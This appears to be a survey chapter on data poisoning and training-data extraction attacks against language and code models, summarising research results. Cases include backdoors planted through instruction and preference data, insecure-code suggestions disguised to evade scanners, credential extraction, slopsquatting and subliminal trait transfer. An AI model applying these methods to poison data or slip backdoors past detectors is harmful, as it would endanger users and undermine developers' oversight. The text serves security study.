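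*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader list of motives for poisoning medical systems, which includes financial gain, harming particular groups of patients, sabotaging a hospital and undermining a competitor. Neither paper documents a real attack. Fraud is the better-supported motive because it is already common in medicine, but exaggerating a bill takes less skill than altering a scan.

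Finlayson and colleagues recommend that scanners store a hash of each image as soon as they take it. This would expose later changes to the file, but not a patch that someone stuck to the lens.

### Poisoning from inside a hospital

Abtahi and colleagues assume the poisoner is an employee, such as a radiology technician, who can add data as part of the job. In one scenario, an insider plants 250 images among a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancer in certain groups of patients. Because health care already serves some groups worse than others, the errors do not look suspicious.

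Privacy laws such as the American HIPAA rules and the European GDPR can make such a pattern harder to find by restricting the comparison of records across patients and hospitals. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sharing their records, so nobody can inspect all the data. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years.

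The paper acknowledges that these estimates are projections. Its claim that 100 to 500 examples are enough for a dataset of any size is also too general. In experiments on ordinary photographs, success varied widely with the attack and the size of the training set, and the 250-document result came from language models. The researchers propose comparing the answers of models from different vendors and years, but nobody has tested this defence in a clinic.

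*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found in experiments with real patient data that poisoned fine-tuning examples could manipulate both open and commercial models in prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Malicious instructions in the prompt also worked, without any change to the training data.

The lack of documented cases outside the laboratory is only weakly reassuring. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when a chatbot's advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company that runs the chatbot, so independent researchers cannot measure the harm.

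### Invented diseases

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. She described it in two blog posts on 15 March and in preprints on 26 April and 6 May, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). The preprints' acknowledgements included a professor at the fictional Starfleet Academy. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless described the condition as "intriguing", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people.

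The timing suggests that this came from live search, although the article describes it as contaminated training data. Copilot gave its answer in April, within weeks of the blog posts and possibly before the first preprint appeared, which was probably too soon for a model to have learned the term in training. When the columnist asked ChatGPT about bixonimania in about May 2026, it did not recognise the term. That single answer is only weak evidence that the model had not learned of the disease in training.

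The fake preprints could still have reached training data through other people's work. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, and the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* asked about it. The preprint server has since removed both preprints, and the condition now has a Wikipedia page, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Future models may therefore learn that bixonimania is a hoax.

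Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported a similar result. They wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to several chatbots. The chatbots often explained the invented terms with confidence, according to a 2025 press release quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz. Neither training nor search is needed to explain this result, because the false information was in the prompt, where cleaning the training data would not have removed it.

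Sellers of treatments have a reason to publish claims that chatbots may repeat. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, for which some private clinics offer stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers. As with the Pravda stories, the chatbots may have found this information through live search or learned it in training. The clinics may have been advertising to patients without intending to influence chatbots.

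## Public source code

Anyone with an account on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, can create a repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Developers of code models download large numbers of repositories and train models to predict what comes next in a program. The models complete a programmer's half-written line or, in newer products, write and run whole programs. A poisoner only has to publish files that the developers will include in their training data. Poison Fountain's faulty code showed that a curation pipeline may remove little of such material.

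Developers often pick repositories by popularity, measured by the stars that GitHub users give them. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports that 600 stars were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories. One person can open many accounts and star their own work, and several online services sell stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) searched GitHub's records for abnormal starring and found that it surged that year. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing phishing malware, so the buyers probably meant to attack people who download code, not to poison training sets. The stars attracted extra attention for less than two months, but a training snapshot taken during that time could include a promoted repository.

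### Suggesting an insecure option

Schuster and colleagues wanted a code-completion model to suggest insecure options when a programmer has to make a security decision. One option was ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption and reveal patterns. Another was SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections. The third was a low number of iterations when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

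The attacker cannot edit the victim's program, so the trigger has to be something programmers write anyway, such as the start of a line that selects an encryption mode. The attacker copies ordinary files from popular repositories and inserts lines that begin this way and end with the insecure option. The files don't have to work, because nobody runs them during training.

To attack a single project, the attacker looks for text that appears in most of its files and almost nowhere else, such as an author's name or a copyright notice. The attacker then plants some files that contain this text and use the insecure option, and others that lack the text and use a secure option.

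The researchers trained two kinds of model on 2,800 popular Python repositories, one based on GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, a completion system unrelated to the later language model of the same name. For the attack on all users, they planted 800 files containing each insecure option, plus some files meant to preserve the model's other suggestions. For attacks on one project through GPT-2, they planted about 6,000 files per project. The table shows how often the insecure option was GPT-2's first suggestion, before and after poisoning.

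| Insecure option | Attack on all users | Attack on one project: its own files | Attack on one project: other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| Too few iterations | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |

The attacks on one project also affected many other files, which makes them easier to notice. An attacker who could fine-tune the model directly was more precise, making ECB the first suggestion in 73.6% of the target's files and 0.3% of others. Pythia's results varied more. Planted files never made ECB its first suggestion, but an attack on individual projects put SSLv3 first in 96.7% of those projects' files and 11.7% of others. Overall accuracy hardly changed in either model.

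### Leaving out the incriminating word

A vulnerability scanner can find these planted files, because the insecure code is in plain view. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of hiding it. The first, Covert, puts the whole planted program inside a comment, which scanners usually ignore. A defender who searches the full text for the insecure code would still find it.

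The second, TrojanPuzzle, never includes the complete insecure code. As a harmless example, suppose one planted text reads "Colour: red. Paint the wall red" and another reads "Colour: green. Paint the wall green". After enough such texts, a model learns to copy the colour from the first sentence into the second. If a user then writes "Colour: blue", the model suggests "Paint the wall blue", although no planted text contained the word "blue". In the real attack, the missing word is part of the insecure code, and the user supplies it in an ordinary line near the top of the file.

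This limits the attack to cases where the user's file already contains the missing piece. Of the relevant files, 98% contained it for one weakness in web pages, but only 37% did for a weakness in database queries.

Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were planted. They targeted four weaknesses, tested each with 40 unseen prompts, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended insecure code. "Simple" is Schuster and colleagues' method, which leaves the insecure code in plain view.

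| Model and size of fine-tuning set | Simple | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 42% | 41% | 20% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 35% | 35% | 19% |

Doubling the clean data made little difference, and tripling it for one weakness barely changed the best success rates. This fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. More rounds of training on the same files weakened the attack. In one test, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% after two rounds to 17.5% after ten.

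Counting an attack as successful if one suggestion in ten is insecure is generous, since the programmer may choose another. The model also produced the insecure code for about 4% of the prompts before any poisoning. *Asleep at the Keyboard* (2021) found that even without an attacker, GitHub Copilot, an early commercial assistant, wrote vulnerable code around 44% of the time in tasks chosen to involve known weaknesses. A poisoner may therefore gain most by choosing a mistake that the model would otherwise rarely make, but Aghakhani and colleagues found such mistakes harder to plant. Their attacks did worst with a piece of insecure code that appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories.

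### Getting past the scanners

TrojanPuzzle hides the insecure code during training, but a scanner can still catch it when the model writes it out. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called CodeBreaker, in which GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites the insecure code and the attacker keeps the versions that evade the most scanners with the fewest changes. The rewritten code is still insecure, but the scanners flag neither the planted files nor the model's suggestions.

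The experiment again used the smaller CodeGen model, with 160 planted files among 80,000. The model suggested the disguised insecure code at least once in ten attempts for 25 of 40 prompts when they contained the trigger, a particular comment, and for one prompt when they didn't. A version disguised further to get past GPT-4 succeeded on 23 prompts.

A programmer is unlikely to write that exact comment, so the researchers also tried a common line of code as the trigger. The attack then worked on up to 28 prompts with the trigger, but also on up to 16 of the 40 without it. An attacker who wants to reach many programmers may not mind this, but it makes the backdoor easier to find by testing the model.

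Searching the training set for unusual files did not help much against the earlier attacks. Schuster and colleagues tested two detectors that look for odd patterns in the model's internal response to each file. Even when given the attacker's own files as examples, the detectors wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files.

Another defence, fine-pruning, removes the parts of the model that are least active on clean data, then retrains it on clean files. It almost completely stopped the poisoned GPT-2 models from putting the insecure option first, but lowered their accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points. It was less effective on CodeGen, where Covert still succeeded on 52.5% of prompts and TrojanPuzzle on 25% after ten rounds of retraining. The defence also needs a retraining set with no planted files. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten into a set of 10,000, three rounds of fine-pruning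 had no effect on the attacks.

### Changing a program's words but not its behaviour

Rewriting can also fool a model that only reads code, which makes it a form of evasion. Take a Python function that calculates an average:

```python
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

Replacing `prices` with `goals` throughout the function does not change what it does, because the computer uses the name only to keep track of a value. But a classifier that sorts programs by topic might then label the function "sport" instead of "finance". A vulnerability detector that has learned to associate a name such as `checked_input` with safe code could make the more serious mistake of classifying vulnerable code as safe because it contains that name.

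Yan and colleagues tested more extensive rewriting, which also disguised the names of risky libraries. They had GPT-4 rewrite 30 kinds of vulnerable code to escape its own detection, then showed the results to two other models. Llama-3 missed the vulnerability in 29 of the 30 cases and Gemini Advanced missed it in 25. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A detector can't treat every disguise as suspicious, because harmless programs use the same techniques. GPT-4 wrongly flagged all 20 harmless examples of one such technique and 13 of 20 examples of another.

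*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack by planting backdoors through rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour.

### Passwords and keys in the training data

Programmers sometimes publish code that still contains a password or an API key, a long string that lets a program use an online service through the key owner's account. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands more leaking every day. A model that memorizes one of these credentials may include it in code it generates for someone else.

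*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested six code-completion tools. The researchers took GitHub files that contained credentials, removed the credentials, and asked the tools to fill the gaps, using 50 prompts for each of 18 types of credential. Two of the recovered credentials still worked. There may have been more, because the researchers made only limited checks.

The attacker's main difficulty is telling a memorized key from an invented one, since both look like random characters. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which differ between real and invented keys. Commercial services usually hide these probabilities.

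Zhao and colleagues try to get around this by training a local substitute for the commercial model. They send the commercial model many variants of the standard code for calling a service, keep the answers whose keys have the right format, and fine-tune the substitute on them. They can then draw unlimited candidate keys from the substitute and discard those with repeated or unusually uniform stretches of characters, which are more common in invented keys.

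In controlled tests, this worked up to 57.1% better than earlier methods. But the researchers had fine-tuned the target models on 500 real keys for those tests, so the results are weak evidence of how many keys a commercial model memorizes. They also report recovering credentials from three deployed systems across OpenAI and Claude Code. A string in the right format may not be a working key, though, and the owner of a working key can cancel it, which makes the model's copy useless.

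### A scam address in ChatGPT's code

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatGPT user who lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. He had asked for a program to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading platform with no official API. ChatGPT wrote code that sent his wallet's private key to a scam website, and the wallet was empty within 30 minutes after he ran it. The scammers had posted instructions for using their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

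Those instructions could also deceive programmers directly, so the case does not prove that anyone meant to poison a model. To see how common the problem was, Chen and colleagues collected known scam sites, used language models to turn their contents into ordinary programming requests, and gave the requests to four commercial and open models. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the answers were malicious.

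The second set of figures is higher partly because the researchers chose requests that had already worked. Neither set measures the risk in everyday programming, since every request started from a scam site. Chen and colleagues conclude that the addresses came from training data. This is plausible, because the study excluded material from search engines and other outside tools, but a model could also invent an address that a scammer happens to own. The researchers recommend checking every address in generated code against lists of known scams, since general safety filters helped little.

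### Attacks on coding agents

A coding agent can run commands on the user's computer as well as suggest code, so a backdoor can do harm before anyone reads the program. Hu and colleagues had little success planting such a backdoor with a few thousand pretraining documents. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who fine-tunes a recent open model on poisoned examples and then offers it to others. A short period of further training restores any lost ability. Some of the poisoned models did better than the originals on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them.

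Other attacks target what the agent reads while it works rather than the model itself. *Trojan Horse* (2026) examines repositories planted for agents to find, and *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) examines prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a coding editor will open. Removing the planted material stops these attacks, but deleting a poisoned repository does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

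### Packages that models invent

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python. Code models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and register malicious packages under those names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of real package names.

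Slopsquatting requires no access to the training data. The model invents a package name without the attacker's involvement, and the malicious code arrives only when someone installs the package registered under that name. The registry can therefore end an attack by deleting the package, although the model may keep recommending the name.

*PackMonitor* (2026) describes the main early study, which collected more than a million package recommendations from 16 models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the prompts on newer models and found that the range had shrunk but the threat remained.

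Checking that a package exists before installing it is no defence once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer with 300 prompts. Their detector found no suspicious package names in 76% of the runs. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages named similarly to well-known projects. An existence check would have accepted all of these, but the detector caught them with a second test, a classifier that uses a package's name and registry record. These packages show that such names are easy to register, but not that attackers have registered them, since a low-quality lookalike is not necessarily malicious.

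## Instructions, ratings and model-written data used after pretraining

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but is not much use in a conversation, so developers turn it into a chatbot by training it on further datasets that show it how to answer, what to refuse and which answers people prefer. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that instruction datasets are small compared with a pretraining corpus. The widely used Alpaca dataset has 52,000 examples, so 100 planted examples would make up about 0.2% of it.

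| Data | What one example contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A request and a good answer | Hired writers, users, compilers of public datasets, other models |
| Comparisons | A request, two answers and a choice between them | Hired raters, sometimes other models |
| User feedback | A request, the chatbot's answer and a vote | Anyone who uses the chatbot |
| Model-written data | Text of any kind | Another model, often one that someone else trained |

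### A hundred examples about James Bond

Some instruction datasets accept outside contributions. Anyone can submit tasks to the public collection Super-NaturalInstructions, and OpenAI has trained models on requests its customers typed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested what a malicious contributor could achieve.

"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" tested whether planted training examples could make a model judge any text that mentions a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. The researchers fine-tuned T5, an open model from Google, on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets about the tone of reviews and comments, and added planted examples to five of the datasets. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 other tasks. After training on 100 planted examples with false labels, about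 2% of the training set, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

Clean-label poisoning was weaker, but 100 correctly labelled examples still caused the model to misclassify 55.6% of the texts, and 400 caused it to misclassify 77.6%. The researchers looked for positive texts that repeat the phrase but would probably be classified as negative by a model, such as "The new James Bond somehow pairs James Bond with James Bond?" The other words give little sign of a good review, so the model has to associate the phrase with positive sentiment to predict the label correctly.

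In a second attack, the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task, such as translation or summarising, when the phrase appeared. The spread of the planted examples across training tasks mattered more than their number. When all 756 were in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop that the phrase caused in an unpoisoned model. When the same number were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. Someone who can contribute to only one task would therefore have much less influence.

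Larger models were easier to poison in the first attack but harder in the second. Wan and colleagues also tried discarding the examples with the highest loss, since models tend to predict planted examples poorly. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half of the planted examples and cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points. These results came from measuring the loss after two rounds of training. After six rounds, the model had learned the planted examples too, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

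### How a reward model turns choices into scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect one, so developers also collect comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability:

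$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-))}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring one is 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If a dishonest rater picks the answer with the lower score, training narrows the gap and may eventually reverse it.

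Developers then let the chatbot write its own answers and adjust it to earn higher scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot during training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the chatbot before this stage. The KL term measures how far the trained chatbot's answers have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The usual algorithm for this step is PPO.

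*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who tries to plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests. The rater adds a trigger to some requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

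Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. It then scored the harmless answer higher in only 44% of test cases with the trigger, down from about 75%. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed the same. But the final chatbot became harmful only when about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000, were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on one topic or the developer ran PPO for two rounds instead of one.

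The reward model's accuracy partly explains the gap. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a reward model with 44% accuracy barely distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones and only weakly trains the chatbot to favor the harmful ones. At a poisoning rate of 5%, accuracy was about 28%, meaning the reward model usually scored harmful answers higher.

### Why rankings are harder to poison than examples

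An attacker who plants an instruction example writes the answer that training makes more likely, while an attacker who rates answers can only choose between those a model has already written. The ratings train a reward model, which then influences the chatbot by scoring new answers that the rater never sees. If the chatbot would give the attacker's preferred answer once in a thousand attempts, a high score for that answer can affect training only on that one attempt. Training also penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its original version, which makes the attack harder.

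Honest raters often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate inconsistent choices. Rando and Tramèr suspect that this also makes it resistant to inconsistent choices an attacker makes deliberately, although they did not test this separately. Their attack also required the developer to reuse the raters' requests in the PPO stage, where the trigger could appear again. A developer could make the attack harder by having one person write the request and another compare the answers, whereas in the Anthropic dataset the same person did both.

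Once established, however, the backdoor also worked on kinds of harmful request that the poisoned comparisons had not covered. Training directly on the same poisoned data as examples did not produce this generalization.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Poisoning the preference data is then closer to writing training examples, because the chatbot learns from the answers in the dataset rather than from answers it generates. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to compare 22 open models with 500 million to 32 billion parameters. Its attacker could also rewrite the preferred answers, unlike Rando and Tramèr's rater.

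In one set of tests, researchers poisoned 3% of the comparisons to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration after a trigger. The average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in one model to 82 in another. Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. In the Yi 1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. The choice of trigger could matter even more. Mentions of Tesla in Llama 3 rose by 6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" but by 94 when it was the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode".

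Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate $r$ and fitted a curve to the share $f$ of answers that mentioned the target. For Tesla and Llama 3, with the first trigger, it was:

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but the formula suggests that small amounts have a smaller effect. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four, starting from 0.06% of answers, so a poisoning rate of 1% raises them only to 0.25% and a rate of 3% to 4.5%.

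Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone trying to find a trigger. They added a year to the end of each request, then poisoned the comparisons marked 2024 or 2025 and left those marked 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama 3 became much less helpful on requests marked 2024 or 2025, and also on those marked 2026 or 2027, which had never appeared in training.

### Poisoning more than one stage

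These studies mostly attack one stage of post-training, but a chatbot goes through several, often with data from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can poison more than one stage. They planted a backdoor for harmful requests in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and in three Qwen 3 models.

The instruction stage had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Training on clean comparisons afterwards, with either DPO or PPO, reduced the rate almost to zero. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot would conclude that the later training had removed the backdoor.

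The table shows what happened in the smallest Qwen model when the attacker could also poison the comparisons used for DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons as the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone. But the datasets differ in size, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. These replaced a much larger number of poisoned comparisons, so the advantage of splitting the attack is greater than the percentages imply.

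The researchers call the apparent weakness of each attack on its own the "single-attacker illusion". The term fits PPO better than DPO, because poisoned comparisons alone were very effective with DPO. With PPO, poisoning either 5% of the comparisons or 2% of the refusals had almost no effect. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen model.

This also casts some doubt on the 5% threshold that Rando and Tramèr found. For simplicity, they also put the poisoned data into the instruction stage, so their attack may have benefited from the same combination. They say the attack also works when that stage is clean. The two studies used different models, triggers and measures of harm, so the disagreement is unresolved.

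The strongest results came from one attacker using the same trigger at both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who did not know of each other and used different triggers. With DPO, the second attacker's trigger had a large effect and the first attacker's trigger had a small one. Including both triggers in a request had about the same effect as including only the second. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Several unconnected attackers are therefore less dangerous than one who can poison data from several suppliers.

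Using clean DPO before PPO also helped, because it left a backdoor from the instruction stage too weak for poisoned comparisons to revive. Some developers now use GRPO with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of human comparisons. Dishonest raters then have no comparisons to poison, but automatic checks work only for tasks with answers that software can verify.

### From Tay to thumbs-up

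Raters usually work under contract, but anyone with an account can vote on a chatbot's answers. The standard example of the risk in learning from the public is Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in March 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Some of its worst messages were copied from users, who had found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Copying requires no training, and Microsoft did not publish enough about the system to show how many of the other messages came from learning. Tay is therefore good evidence that users will try to make a model misbehave but weak evidence that they can poison one, although writers on machine learning security often describe the incident as poisoning.

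Later work examined feedback that is clearly training data. *FDI* (2024) studied attacks on code-generation systems through programmers' feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one ordinary user could change a chatbot for everybody by writing requests and voting on the answers. The user cannot write the answers, but can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then vote for the false one whenever it appears.

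The researchers simulated this with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag. They trained the model on 2,000 votes, 200 of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose it in 51%, or 65% if the attacker also included the question "What is a wag?" in the requests.

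The model rarely repeated the claim when asked an open question, which is how people normally use a chatbot. Even with 10,000 votes, half of them the attacker's, it did so only 16% of the time. Writing the false answers straight into the training data was again much more effective, succeeding on 93% of open questions. The exception was insecure code, where the model left out a security check in 60% of its programs after training on 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned. It had presumably seen that shortcut many times in pretraining, so the votes only had to make the model use it more often.

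Hillel and colleagues also planted false financial news and varied the amount of honest feedback. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time on a multiple-choice test, compared with 34% before the attack. They conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for backdoors in fine-tuning. The attack's success also depended on the training method. With DPO, the paper reports figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions about the wag, although it calls the effects comparable.

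No one has shown that this works on a commercial chatbot, whose operator may limit how much one account can contribute. Feedback can also cause harm without a plan to poison anything. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for answers it should have refused to give. A developer who trained on that praise would reward the failure. (Votes on public leaderboards rank models instead of training them, and attacks on those votes are a separate problem.)

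### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Having another model write the training data is cheap and avoids dishonest raters and careless users. Developers can read the text and remove anything objectionable, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, called subliminal learning, that this filtering does not catch.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers, which did not mention cats. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in a small open Qwen model.

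The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when they do not. A hypothetical model with one parameter shows why a shared start might matter. The parameter starts at 1 and affects both the numbers the model writes and its preference for cats. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its parameter to 1.2, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts at 1 and learns to copy those numbers also moves to 1.2, so it comes to prefer cats too. A model built differently could copy the numbers by changing a parameter that has nothing to do with cats.

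Researchers disagree about the details of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers who retrain the whole model may face less risk. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect could occur by accident or serve as a poisoning attack, and that people cannot see the patterns involved by inspecting the data.

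The original version is weak as an attack because the attacker needs the same starting model as the victim and because clean data dilutes the effect. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues almost eliminated the effect by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher. But the same paper cites a subliminal backdoor for political bias that another researcher planted by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 examples. In some of the paper's own experiments, adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples made the poison stronger, so dilution is not a dependable defence.

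*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts subliminal learning into an attack that passes a liking for a person, country or religion between unrelated models through ordinary-looking answers. For example, text from Google's Gemma 3 influenced GPT-4.1. The effect varied widely between models. After training on data meant to favour Ronald Reagan, one Qwen model named him as its favourite in 96% of answers, while a newer Gemma model did so in 6%.

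None of the 11 filters and other data defences the researchers tested reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model that was given an exact description of how the attack worked and what it promoted, and another rewrote every answer. But the researchers poisoned every example in their main datasets, which an outside contributor could rarely do. When they mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each.

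This result differs from those for rare triggers and invented animals, probably because here ordinary answers show the model how to answer without favouring Britain or Reagan. An attacker therefore has the best chance of succeeding by supplying a whole dataset, which is plausible when developers download model-written datasets from strangers.

Defenders have had more success when they look beyond single examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods that compare the average effect of whole datasets on a model's internal activity. It also describes a method that combines models trained on several datasets so that a trait from a minority of the datasets does not show in the answers, though this does not stop any of the models from learning the trait. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning the finished model sometimes exposed the attack, but less often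 when the preference appeared only after a trigger. They recommend both questioning the model and keeping records of where each dataset came from.

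## Emails, books and pictures recovered from trained models

Anyone who can query a model can try to extract its training data, and almost everyone can query a public chatbot. The people harmed are usually those whose data the developers collected, such as a person whose phone number was on a web page or a novelist whose book was in a pirated collection.

### Measuring memorization

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text and gives the model the first 50. If the model continues with exactly the next 50, the passage counts as extracted. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the result never changes. Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, and a passage that fails to appear once may appear on the tenth attempt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore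 measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the whole continuation:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is token number $t$ of the passage. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, $p$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 0.5% chance of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once is 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. In one case reported by Hayes and colleagues, a test that always takes the model's most likely token missed a passage because the correct token ranked second at one point. Random sampling produced the passage 16.2% of the time. An attacker looking for a credit card number can tolerate many wrong answers because they can check each number elsewhere.

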